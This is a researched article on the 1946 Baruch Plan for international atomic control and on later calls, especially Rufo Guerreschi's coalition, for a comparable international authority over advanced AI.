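# Calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI" since 2023

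## What the 1946 Baruch Plan proposed and why it failed

The Baruch Plan was a United States proposal for the international control of atomic energy, which Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It would have created a world authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. States that broke the rules would have faced penalties that no great power could veto, and the United States would have given up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority never came into being.

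Since 2023, a civil-society coalition and several commentators have used the name "Baruch Plan" to argue for a global authority over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Judging what they have borrowed requires knowing what Baruch proposed and how much of it was his own.

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and few people in Washington expected that to last. In Moscow in December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created the twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission a month later and asked it to propose safeguards and the elimination of atomic weapons. The UN Security Council would be responsible for any enforcement, and its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could each veto substantive decisions. The American delegate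 needed a plan for the Commission's first meeting.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The State Department gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and the committee left the difficult analysis to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. It included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants worked for more than seven weeks, and their March 1946 report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

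In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea most people had first, which was to outlaw the bomb, let nations develop atomic power for peaceful ends, and send inspectors to check. Producing atomic power and building a bomb share many of the same steps and use the same mines, refineries and reactors. If a nation may lawfully take those steps, inspectors have to work out what it intends, and the only real assurance is the nation's word.

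Inspection alone would be hard to carry out. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors, and they would have to check on people as well as gauges. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Good scientists would not want the job. But the consultants gave most weight to rivalry between nations. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start cheating itself, and inspection alone would not remove that suspicion.

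The consultants' solution relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can feed one, but only with uranium to start it. Rich deposits of either metal occur only under special geological conditions, which limited what an international body would have to control. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control both metals from the mine onward. It would own or lease the deposits, mine and refine the ore, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Under this arrangement, known as international ownership, an international body runs the dangerous activity itself instead of monitoring nations that run it.

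The consultants' scheme still included inspection, but inspectors would have much less to do. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any mine opened by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what the owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light".

Barnard and colleagues left a good deal in national and private hands, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and even some power reactors, provided these ran on "denatured" fuel, which was treated so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to shift. That was one reason they wanted the Authority to do research as well as own facilities, since only an agency at the forefront of the field could tell when the line had moved.

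The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token defence against a government that seized the Authority's plants on its soil. Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that a seizure would warn the other nations and leave them with similar facilities of their own. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that the board expected roughly a year to pass before the offender had enough bombs to be a serious threat, and that it foresaw war as the probable outcome.

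The consultants proposed no penalties and no change to the Security Council veto. According to Wu, this was deliberate, because James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had cautioned them at the outset that sanctions were the Security Council's business. They also said little about the American arsenal. Control would be introduced in stages, starting with raw materials, and the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the consultants left the timing to the government.

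### What Baruch added

President Truman named Baruch as the American delegate on 18 March 1946, apparently for his political standing, since the Senate trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He thought the consultants' plan provided only a warning, and he wanted to know what would happen after it. When he raised penalties with the Acheson and Lilienthal groups, they unanimously opposed him, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal conceded that the plan gave only a warning, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch kept pressing and, according to Wu, eventually got Truman's approval for sanctions that could not be vetoed.

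Baruch's speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the core of the consultants' scheme. He renamed the body the International Atomic Development Authority and gave it "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities, with power to license and inspect the rest. His wording was somewhat looser than theirs. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, but Baruch spoke of bringing uranium and thorium under its "dominion" and let the form of control vary by deposit.

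His sanctions were new. The treaty was to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing property that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms

Baruch wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, but he did not specify them and left their severity to the signatory nations. He suggested that individuals might be held responsible for violations under the principles of the Nuremberg trials. In private discussions beforehand, he had accepted that war might be the last resort. Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the automatic punishment as going much further than anything Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

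Baruch wanted to remove the veto over sanctions. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could protect itself or a friend. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the Commission. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debate. The consultants had made a similar estimate, but they had treated the year as time in which other countries could react. Baruch did not trust those countries to react unless the treaty already bound them.

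Baruch also set the order of events. First, the nations would agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and establish punishments. Then bomb-making would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of as the treaty prescribed, and the Authority would receive full production know-how. Truman was blunter in a letter to Baruch that July, writing that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Neither the speech nor the later American papers gave a date for the last step or a test for when it was due.

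### Three kinds of veto

People use "the veto" to refer to at least three different powers when they discuss the Baruch Plan, and they often treat them as one. Baruch opposed only one of these powers.

Baruch wanted to remove the *veto over punishment*, a great power's ability to block penalties for a violation. But he said in the speech that he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", and the American delegation repeated afterwards that the waiver would cover only atomic energy.

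A *veto over decisions* is a state's ability to block the Authority's ordinary business, such as siting a reactor or granting a licence. The speech has no passage about it. An American memorandum of July 1946 left administrative decisions to the Authority alone. By the end of the year the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had also accepted that the control bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases", but he never specified which cases.

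A *veto over adoption* is a state's ability to stop a treaty from being agreed or entering into force by withholding its consent. Baruch left this veto in place. He spoke of a pact that the world would join, made American participation subject to "our constitutional processes", and held back most of the secret information until the treaty was ratified. The American delegation's legal argument was that the waiver took nothing away from the Charter's rule of great-power unanimity, because states would enter the arrangement freely. A government that disliked the terms could therefore decline them, and the plan included no way to deal with a great power that did.

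### The Soviet reply and the votes

Gromyko responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. A convention would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of all existing bombs within three months of its conclusion. Committees would then work out how to exchange scientific information and secure compliance. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone had agreed how to check on the other countries. Gromyko also opposed any change to the veto, saying that attempts to weaken great-power unanimity "should be resisted".

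In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. At the end of that month, according to the N.Z. Press Association dispatch *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He also denied that Moscow wanted to leave punishment to national governments, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. He meant the existing Council, where permanent members could veto such sanctions.

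The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises cables from Stalin's papers in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried in November that the Soviet proposals looked weak because they included nothing about international control. Stalin let him add permanent control and inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Days before, Molotov had publicly denounced Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly.

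Baruch forced a vote, and on 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report built on his proposals, including the ban on vetoing punishment, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Later histories often give the date as 31 December, the day the report went to the Security Council. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home Gromyko's three main objections: the report did not place the control system specifically within the Security Council, its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and prohibition of the bomb ought to come first.

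Kihss's report for the *New York Herald Tribune* was too hopeful in calling the day a triumph for the American plan and the veto its only major point of divergence. Gromyko's demand that prohibition come first was just as large a disagreement. The Commission's ten-to-nothing vote was also not binding, because its report needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

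Wu describes how the talks failed over the next three years. Baruch resigned after the vote. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission adopted a second report in September, again with ten votes in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to stop work. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and the news became public on 23 September. The Assembly let the talks lapse in November.

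### Why it failed

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The debate is over whether the United States could have made any offer the Soviets would have accepted.

The strongest evidence that agreement was never possible is the Soviet bomb programme. Stalin ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection of what Stalin thought is weaker evidence than the date of the programme. According to the Wilson Center account, the careful Soviet drafting of late 1946 does not necessarily mean that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He had reason to deny the Americans a propaganda victory in any case.

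Others put more of the blame on how the Americans designed the plan. Wu thinks the consultants worked out what would control atomic energy but hardly asked what the Soviet Union could accept, and that the diplomats then relied on the technical case as if it settled the politics. The terms looked poor from Moscow. The historian George Quester, whom Wu quotes, described the bargain as requiring the Soviets to give up any early move towards nuclear equality in exchange for relief from the threat of a surprise American atomic attack. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, stressed the Soviet fear of foreigners in positions of authority on Soviet soil, and speculated that the Soviets might have compromised somewhat on inspectors if the United States had recognised a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. Wu calls this a hypothesis that nobody could prove or disprove, which seems right.

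Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the postwar arms talks, criticized the veto waiver for letting the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason." He argued that it shifted the quarrel from how to control atomic energy to the basic terms of the postwar settlement. He also thought the Americans missed a chance to bargain when the Soviet side offered majority voting inside the control body. The American position was also inconsistent, because Washington had backed the veto when the powers negotiated the UN Charter so that others could not order American troops into action. Baruch was asking Moscow for a concession that the Senate would not have made as a general rule. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that all the great powers would vigorously oppose losing the veto over enforcement.

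Still, dropping the waiver probably would not have saved the plan, because the dispute over sequence would have remained. Bechhoefer called that dispute perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two sides. A US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *international control*, describes the deadlock similarly, with the United States unwilling to surrender its deterrent without adequate controls and the Soviet Union unwilling to surrender its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side moved at all in six months, which overlooks the small Soviet concessions on inspection and majority voting but is fair on the main point.

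American sincerity is open to question too. The United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech. By January 1947, in Bechhoefer's judgement, American demobilisation had gone so far that a Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that the administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to end the talks, amid rising mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. This explanation fits the evidence better than any that rests on one clause of the plan.

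### What an advocate can borrow

Four parts of the 1946 proposal can travel to another technology, and they come apart easily.

*Ownership* means that an international body runs the dangerous activity itself. Baruch took this idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, so a "Baruch Plan for AI" that proposes only ownership is, strictly speaking, a revival of Lilienthal's plan.

*Sanctions* are penalties that the treaty sets before anyone violates it. A general willingness to punish violators does not distinguish the Baruch Plan, since Gromyko also professed it.

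The *veto waiver* removes the great powers' ability to block those penalties. Baruch added it himself, and it was his most contentious contribution. Proposals for majority voting inside an agency, or for adopting a treaty without every state's consent, concern a different veto.

In Baruch's sequence, controls and punishments would come first and the leading power would disarm last. Anyone who asks the leading power to stop before the controls exist is proposing the same order as Gromyko did on 19 June.

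## References to the plan by AI founders and researchers, 2023–2024

The campaign for a Baruch Plan for AI borrows some of its authority from people who do not belong to it. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur, convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. In a funding appeal from around the start of 2026, Guerreschi names five well-known figures who have "independently called for or endorsed" the model:

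- Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic
- Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired the UK government's AI taskforce
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk
- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks
- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*

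Guerreschi makes clear that none of the five is a member of the Coalition, but he describes their views as a "consensus" that somebody has to turn into action. In June 2024, before the Coalition existed, he said in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (Guerreschi, 2024) that nobody had yet "convincingly made a case" for such a plan, although four of the five had already made the remarks he now lists. His earlier judgement was closer to the truth, because only Hogarth can be shown to have called for something like the Baruch Plan, and he did so in 2018.

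### Clark's analogy

The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) opens with a business columnist's conversation with Clark at Anthropic's San Francisco offices in May 2023. Clark drew an analogy between the Baruch Plan and the need for countries to co-ordinate to stop harmful AI from proliferating. The article paraphrases the remark rather than quoting it.

Clark was comparing a detailed scheme with a general need. His reported remark doesn't mention sanctions or the veto. The column comes closest to mentioning ownership in the columnist's own description of the plan as a failed effort to put atomic weapons "under UN control". Guerreschi writes that Clark "suggested the Baruch Plan for AI governance", but the column reports only a sympathetic comparison.

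The concern behind it also differed from the Coalition's. The columnist found that the field's pioneers worried less about machines that might one day outthink people than about dangers in the products they were already making. The Coalition's first demand, by contrast, is a treaty that reliably prevents superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds.

The columnist felt a "tingle" at Clark's words, because founders do not usually liken their products to nuclear bombs and even a tangential comparison seemed like a turning point. But The Economist gave the piece a hostile headline and, in the line below it, accused the big companies of wanting to "hold back open-source competitors". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a congressional hearing that same month that regulation was critical.

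The suspicion probably arises from the cost of licences and safety tests, which a company with rich backers can pay more easily than a small one. Google pledged up to $2 billion to Anthropic in 2023, according to Axios (2024). Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter, would be even worse off because they cannot take responsibility for what others do with the copies.

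### How good is the charge of self-interest?

The charge is a weak objection to the Baruch Plan itself. The 1946 plan would have taken dangerous work away from every nation, including the one in the lead. Under a similar plan for AI, a company in Anthropic's position would have to hand its most advanced work to an international body, and a company trying to beat its competitors would have little reason to want this.

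The charge applies more strongly to non-proliferation, which is a different bargain from Baruch's plan. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five existing nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other parties promised not to acquire any. A similar arrangement for AI would suit the leading AI companies very well. Clark's remark, as reported, linked Baruch's plan to the goal of stopping proliferation, but the two would affect Anthropic in opposite ways. The Economist's print headline was "Non-proliferation treaties".

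Anthropic says it was worried about public safety. Amodei, its chief executive, writes that it was clear to the company in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons. He also concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that their rules can be ineffective and burdensome. Clark told Axios in January 2024 that the company wanted to be "honest brokers" who passed information to lawmakers. Both men have an interest in the matter, so their accounts are not conclusive.

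Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, has suggested a motive that the columnist did not mention. On the podcast Manifold in April 2026, he said that company leaders who acknowledge the danger have more legitimacy with their staff, many of whom believe the danger is real, and that leaders who dismiss it have more trouble hiring talented people. He was still "pretty sure" that many of the leaders were sincere.

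Bengio, who has no leading AI company to protect, gives a better reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a blog post of July 2024. He accepts that open release may do more good than harm for now. But a developer cannot repair a flaw in a model once other people have copies of it, and Bengio expects later models to be dangerous enough for that to matter. He argues that governments, not company bosses, should decide which models are too dangerous to release openly. He adds that many opponents of regulation are self-interested too, since they stand to profit from faster development.

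Bengio takes the worry about monopoly seriously, because training the most advanced systems costs so much that only a few organisations will be able to do it, giving them immense power. He would require them to include outside representatives in their governance and accept more public scrutiny. So the case for restricting open models does not depend on the companies' motives, but restricting open models without also constraining the companies would give them much of what The Economist suspected they wanted.

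The dispute has continued for years since the column. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a similar attack from Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025. The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences and is known for slow bureaucracy. Fortune's headline also includes the counterargument that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

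### Hogarth's call of 2018

In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth predicted that governments would come to see machine learning as the key to economic and military strength. They would subsidise national companies, block foreign takeovers and possibly nationalise firms, and their rivalry would speed up the technology's development. He argued that governments' slow start did not show what they might do later, citing the Manhattan Project, which grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years.

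Hogarth expected this nationalism but did not welcome it. He wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS, under a non-profit world organisation that reflected the interests of all countries. He described this organisation as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He considered OpenAI, then a non-profit, a step in that direction. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the following year.

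He considered it naive to expect such an organisation soon. In the meantime, he wanted Britain to protect its own AI companies, and he wished that DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, were independent again. He also wanted investment in organisations that could counteract such protectionism. He ended the essay by calling for something "analogous to The Baruch Plan led by organisations like DeepMind and OpenAI" and promising to write more about it.

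Hogarth does call for such a plan, though only in one sentence. The world organisation he proposes comes close to international ownership. He mentions neither sanctions nor the veto, and both would be hard to add because he wants laboratories to lead, and they can pool their research but cannot bind a great power to accept punishment. Baruch, by contrast, spoke for a government that had the bomb and was offering to give it up on certain conditions.

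Guerreschi identifies Hogarth by his connection with the UK AI Safety Institute, which makes the reference look more official than it was, since Hogarth was a private investor in 2018. By the time he chaired the taskforce that became the institute, his public position had changed. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, cites a 2023 essay by Hogarth for the phrase "godlike AI" and for the view that stopping the race towards it was a crucial priority. Stopping the race would not necessarily involve a world body that owns anything.

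The 2018 essay also gives reason to doubt Guerreschi's word "independently". In it, Hogarth thanks Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, for his comments, five years before Clark brought up Baruch with The Economist. Tallinn has invested in Clark's company and calls Bostrom a friend. Because these people belong to overlapping circles, their agreement is weaker evidence for the idea than agreement among strangers would be, though these connections don't show who took the analogy from whom.

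### Bengio's parenthesis

Guerreschi quotes only Bengio among the five. According to Guerreschi, Bengio described the Baruch Plan on a podcast in July 2024 as "an important avenue to explore to avoid a globally catastrophic outcome". Bengio used the same words about international treaties in general in his blog post that month.

Bengio mentions the Baruch Plan one sentence earlier, in brackets. Responding to people who think that treaties on AI will not work, he says that history has examples of treaties that happened, or at least helps to explain why some fail. He finds the Baruch Plan "particularly interesting" because the United States was proposing to share nuclear weapons research with the Soviet Union. This summary is generous, since the know-how would have gone to the international Authority rather than to Moscow. Bengio uses the plan as a historical example without endorsing it, and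 does not discuss its provisions on ownership, sanctions or waiving the veto.

Bengio's proposal emphasizes verification. A treaty needs a common interest, in this case the survival of humanity, and a way to verify that everyone complies. Verification is the harder condition to meet for AI because software is easy to change and hide. Bengio sees the most hope in controlling hardware. Very few companies can make the advanced chips that train the most capable systems, so governments might require chips that cannot be concealed and that run only code approved by "a mutually chosen authority".

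The Acheson–Lilienthal Report applied similar reasoning to uranium but proposed that an international body own it. Bengio's authority would approve code, and he does not suggest that it should own the chips or the laboratories. He admits that the method would fail if somebody found a way to train such systems at a tiny fraction of today's cost, or if thieves could copy a finished model, so he wants several layers of safeguards. To give poorer countries a reason to sign, the treaty would have to share AI's benefits and rule out its use for domination.

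Bengio was not opposed to joint institutions, and he mentions in the post that he had published a paper on multilateral governance of AI laboratories. About two weeks before the post, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi had urged him and two other leading AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, to help write an "Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI". Bengio's post did not go that far, referring to 1946 in a parenthesis.

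### Tallinn and Bostrom

Guerreschi is the only source for Tallinn's reference to the plan on a podcast in December 2023. He writes that Tallinn "suggested it", but does not name the podcast or quote him. His account does not show whether Tallinn was making a proposal or a passing comparison, or whether he mentioned ownership, sanctions or the veto. Some sympathy from Tallinn would not be surprising, since a fund he finances has given the Coalition money.

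Bostrom's discussion is the most detailed of the five and the furthest from a recommendation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks what a project would do if it got far enough ahead in AI to dominate the world. It might use its lead to create a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. He uses the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a test case. The United States could have tried to make its monopoly permanent by threatening a first strike against any country that started building a bomb, and some prominent intellectuals urged it to. Or it could have used its position to set up an international body strong enough to hold the monopoly instead. Bostrom presents the Baruch Plan as an attempt at this milder course.

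Of the statements on Guerreschi's list that survive in print, only Bostrom's covers all three elements: control by an international agency, penalties and the veto waiver. He also says the plan failed because Stalin expected the Soviet Union and its allies to be outvoted. But he is discussing how a leading power behaves, and he does not call for the plan to be revived. Guerreschi accurately claims only that Bostrom "referenced the model".

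Elsewhere in the book Bostrom favours international collaboration and argues that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, which assumes that somebody will build it. Tallinn said on Manifold that his friend Bostrom seems to have turned to worrying whether humanity will meet its responsibility to develop "something bigger". If Tallinn is right, Bostrom is awkward to cite in support of a treaty against superintelligence.

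### Later statements on international control

In a 2025 essay, Clark wrote that the rest of the world will want a vote over AI and deserves one, and that developers should listen more to labour groups and religious leaders. This argument about consent leaves open who would count the votes and what the votes would require Anthropic to do.

Asked on Manifold about a campaign for an international treaty by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, Tallinn said treaties would be easier if more countries understood how much trouble the AI race, which is mostly in the United States, had put them in. He sees four players: the AI companies, the American government, the Chinese government and everyone else. In his view, the American government is the strongest but is "deeply conflicted", because much of its economic advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain.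 The Chinese government says it is open to co-ordination, but he cannot tell what it intends. The rest of the world has most of the people and resources but has not yet used them to bargain.

The nuclear precedent he cited in that conversation was the long effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The powers that led that effort kept their own weapons, so the comparison raises the same difficulty as Clark's remark.

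Bengio has continued to support international action in broad terms. He signed a declaration by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, that gives the United Nations "an essential role" in AI safety. He has also pursued a technical remedy, which he described in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours as an AI that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

Bengio's firmest commitment is to a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio among the initial signatories. The statement does not propose an international owner, set penalties or address vetoes. It puts prohibition first, as Gromyko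 did in June 1946. In one respect its demand is easier to meet than Gromyko's, because no country had a superintelligence to give up in 2025.

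## Rufo Guerreschi's proposal for an International AI Development Authority

Before he had a coalition, Guerreschi campaigned for a new intergovernmental organisation (IGO) for AI through the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which he ran from March 2023. The initiative was a campaign by the Trustless Computing Association, the Geneva non-profit he heads. He described the proposed organisation in essays, open letters and prospectuses up to the middle of 2024. His *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* adapts the organisation's name from Baruch's International Atomic Development Authority. He put the name forward as a question, and in several other texts he writes only of "the IGO".

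### The argument of June 2024

Guerreschi made his main case in the op-ed *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, which he also published on the website Other News under a title ending "Only a 'Baruch Plan for AI' Can Save Us". The week before, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had announced the company Safe Superintelligence, with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

Guerreschi sees the AI race as a contest among a handful of states, in two groups led by the United States and China, rather than among companies, as the press describes it. Some of his evidence is thin, such as the new company's Israeli office and the Gulf money behind the investor SoftBank. He is more convincing when he asks readers to imagine running a national security agency in Washington or Beijing. He suggests that if the other side might pull far ahead in military AI, readers in that position would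 press on, even at the risk of setting off a system nobody could stop. That argument holds no matter who finances the laboratories, and it explains why he wants a treaty rather than company pledges.

He then argues that people probably could not control a superintelligence. By definition it could do the work of the best AI scientists, so it could improve itself, and each improvement would speed up the next. He calls the likelihood of keeping control "exceedingly low", though he supports this mainly by comparing the system's speed and intellect with people's. He allows that an uncontrolled system might protect people. If anyone did keep control, he expects it would be the leaders of the country that built the system, which he also considers a bad outcome because it would concentrate power beyond any democratic check. He therefore wants an international body whether or not a superintelligence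 can be controlled.

Guerreschi portrays Sutskever as doing his best within the AI race, and Robert Oppenheimer as having tried to end the nuclear arms race. He writes that Oppenheimer opposed colleagues at Los Alamos who wanted to go on to the hydrogen bomb, and largely wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in early 1946. Guerreschi wants today's leading AI scientists to follow Oppenheimer's example.

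Atomic Archive also credits Oppenheimer with most of the report. But Guerreschi misidentifies its sponsors as the Secretary of State and the head of the US atomic commission, when Acheson was the Under Secretary and Lilienthal still ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. More importantly, Oppenheimer did not write the Baruch Plan. Arms Control Association's *Going for Baruch* describes the report as the heart of the plan "with significant amendments", the most important of which were the sanctions and the veto waiver. A scientist who followed Oppenheimer's example would propose international ownership and leave punishment to others. The State Department, representing the only country with the bomb, had asked for Oppenheimer's report, but no government had asked Sutskever for anything similar.

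### The safety agency and the IT security agency

The organisation would have three agencies under one governing structure. Their names change from text to text, but their jobs stay fairly constant.

The AI safety agency would decide which kinds of AI development and use are hazardous, keep the definitions up to date and enforce a worldwide ban on them. In Guerreschi's open letter to OpenAI, *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023), it would work with the intelligence agencies of member and non-member countries. He gives these agencies a role because he believes they did more than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, as he explains in his October 2023 essay, *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*. The first version of his proposal, *Harnessing AI Risk* (June 2023),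 says more explicitly that the agency would extend the existing surveillance of weapons proliferators to every sizeable data centre and to advanced AI researchers, who would work under the kind of scrutiny that nuclear and bioweapons scientists already face.

The IT security agency has no counterpart in the 1946 plan. It would certify, and at first build, computer systems that rival governments could all trust. Some would monitor and control advanced AI, and others would carry confidential talks between diplomats. Guerreschi argues that the United States and Russia were able to leave arms treaties by accusing each other of cheating because no outside body could settle who was right. Monitoring equipment that both sides trust would help with this problem. In June 2023 he estimated the cost at under 100 million Swiss francs and the time at under two years, reasoning that engineers could use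 proven components.

This agency was already a project of Guerreschi's association, which had launched it in Geneva in June 2021 as the Trustless Computing Certification Body, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Guerreschi then wrote it into the AI plan, which explains why a proposal about superintelligence discusses secure mobile phones for diplomats at such length.

### The jointly owned AI lab

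The Global Public Benefit AI Lab is the part of the proposal that most resembles Baruch's Authority. Member states and AI companies would own it together, and the states would govern it democratically. It would build the most capable AI that people can still control. Profits and some control would go to the member states and directly to their citizens.

How much the Lab would own changed between versions of the proposal. Under the June 2023 version, member states would hand over all their advanced AI capabilities, including military ones, and the safety agency would ban dangerous AI everywhere else. Member states would also have to make it a crime for their experts to join dangerous AI projects abroad, and might impose "a sort of 'conscription'". That November, Guerreschi asked OpenAI to bring all its basic research into the consortium. Under his mid-2024 prospectus, *Global Public Benefit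 AI Lab*, companies would contribute staff, expertise and only a "portion" of their intellectual property, and would keep developing and selling their own models within safety limits.

The Lab's aim softened in the same way, from "decisive" global supremacy to "leadership or co-leadership". Co-leadership implies that others would also develop leading systems, whereas Baruch gave his Authority the "sole and exclusive right" to do research on atomic explosives. Guerreschi's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* says the organisation "may also decide" to take exclusive control of one or a few of the most capable systems. But as of 2024 the Lab looks more like a publicly owned competitor to OpenAI and Google than an owner of all dangerous AI.

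The companies would receive a share of the Lab's revenue, long-term contracts with member governments and permanent access to what the Lab produced. Guerreschi designed these terms so that the companies' market value could keep growing. He says American companies have a duty to their shareholders and would not join otherwise. He may be right, but the terms weaken one of the better defences of a Baruch Plan, that a company seeking its own advantage would have no reason to want one.

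AI development outside the Lab would depend on where the safety agency drew the line between safe and dangerous systems. In June 2023 Guerreschi proposed that an AI system count as human-controllable if experts put the risk of its causing extinction or severe catastrophe over the next century below one in a million, or a similarly tiny figure. Nobody knows how to make such an estimate reliably. Under the later submittal, the organisation would instead set and revise a "measurable, arbitrary definition" of safe AI. Baruch also expected his dividing line to move, but he could start from quantities of uranium and plutonium that inspectors can weigh.

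The Lab might also build the superintelligence that the plan is meant to prevent. In the op-ed, Guerreschi gives it a sizeable research programme on "safe and beneficial superintelligence", in case it has to build one before somebody else does. In the prospectus, he allows that, after wide consultation, the organisation might relax its safety requirements or even "intentionally unleash" a superintelligence. In the 2023 version, he anticipates the possible release of an "Enlightened AI", which he describes as "a sort of AI God". The campaign he went on to lead makes a treaty against superintelligence its first demand, so either his view or his emphasis changed.

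### How it would be paid for

Guerreschi estimated in November 2023 that the Lab would need $10–20 billion, and in 2024 that it would need at least $15 billion. Most of the money would come through project finance, in which lenders are repaid from the project's own income. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors would supply the capital, partly in exchange for non-voting shares so that they could not buy influence. To reassure lenders, governments would commit in advance to buy the Lab's services. The Lab would earn money by licensing its technology, leasing infrastructure and issuing certificates of compliance. If it certified other companies' systems, it would be judging its own competitors.

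One of his models is ITER, the $20 billion international fusion reactor. He points out that fusion still has to be made to work, whereas language models already earn revenue. But lenders would want to know whether customers would buy from this Lab rather than from its rivals.

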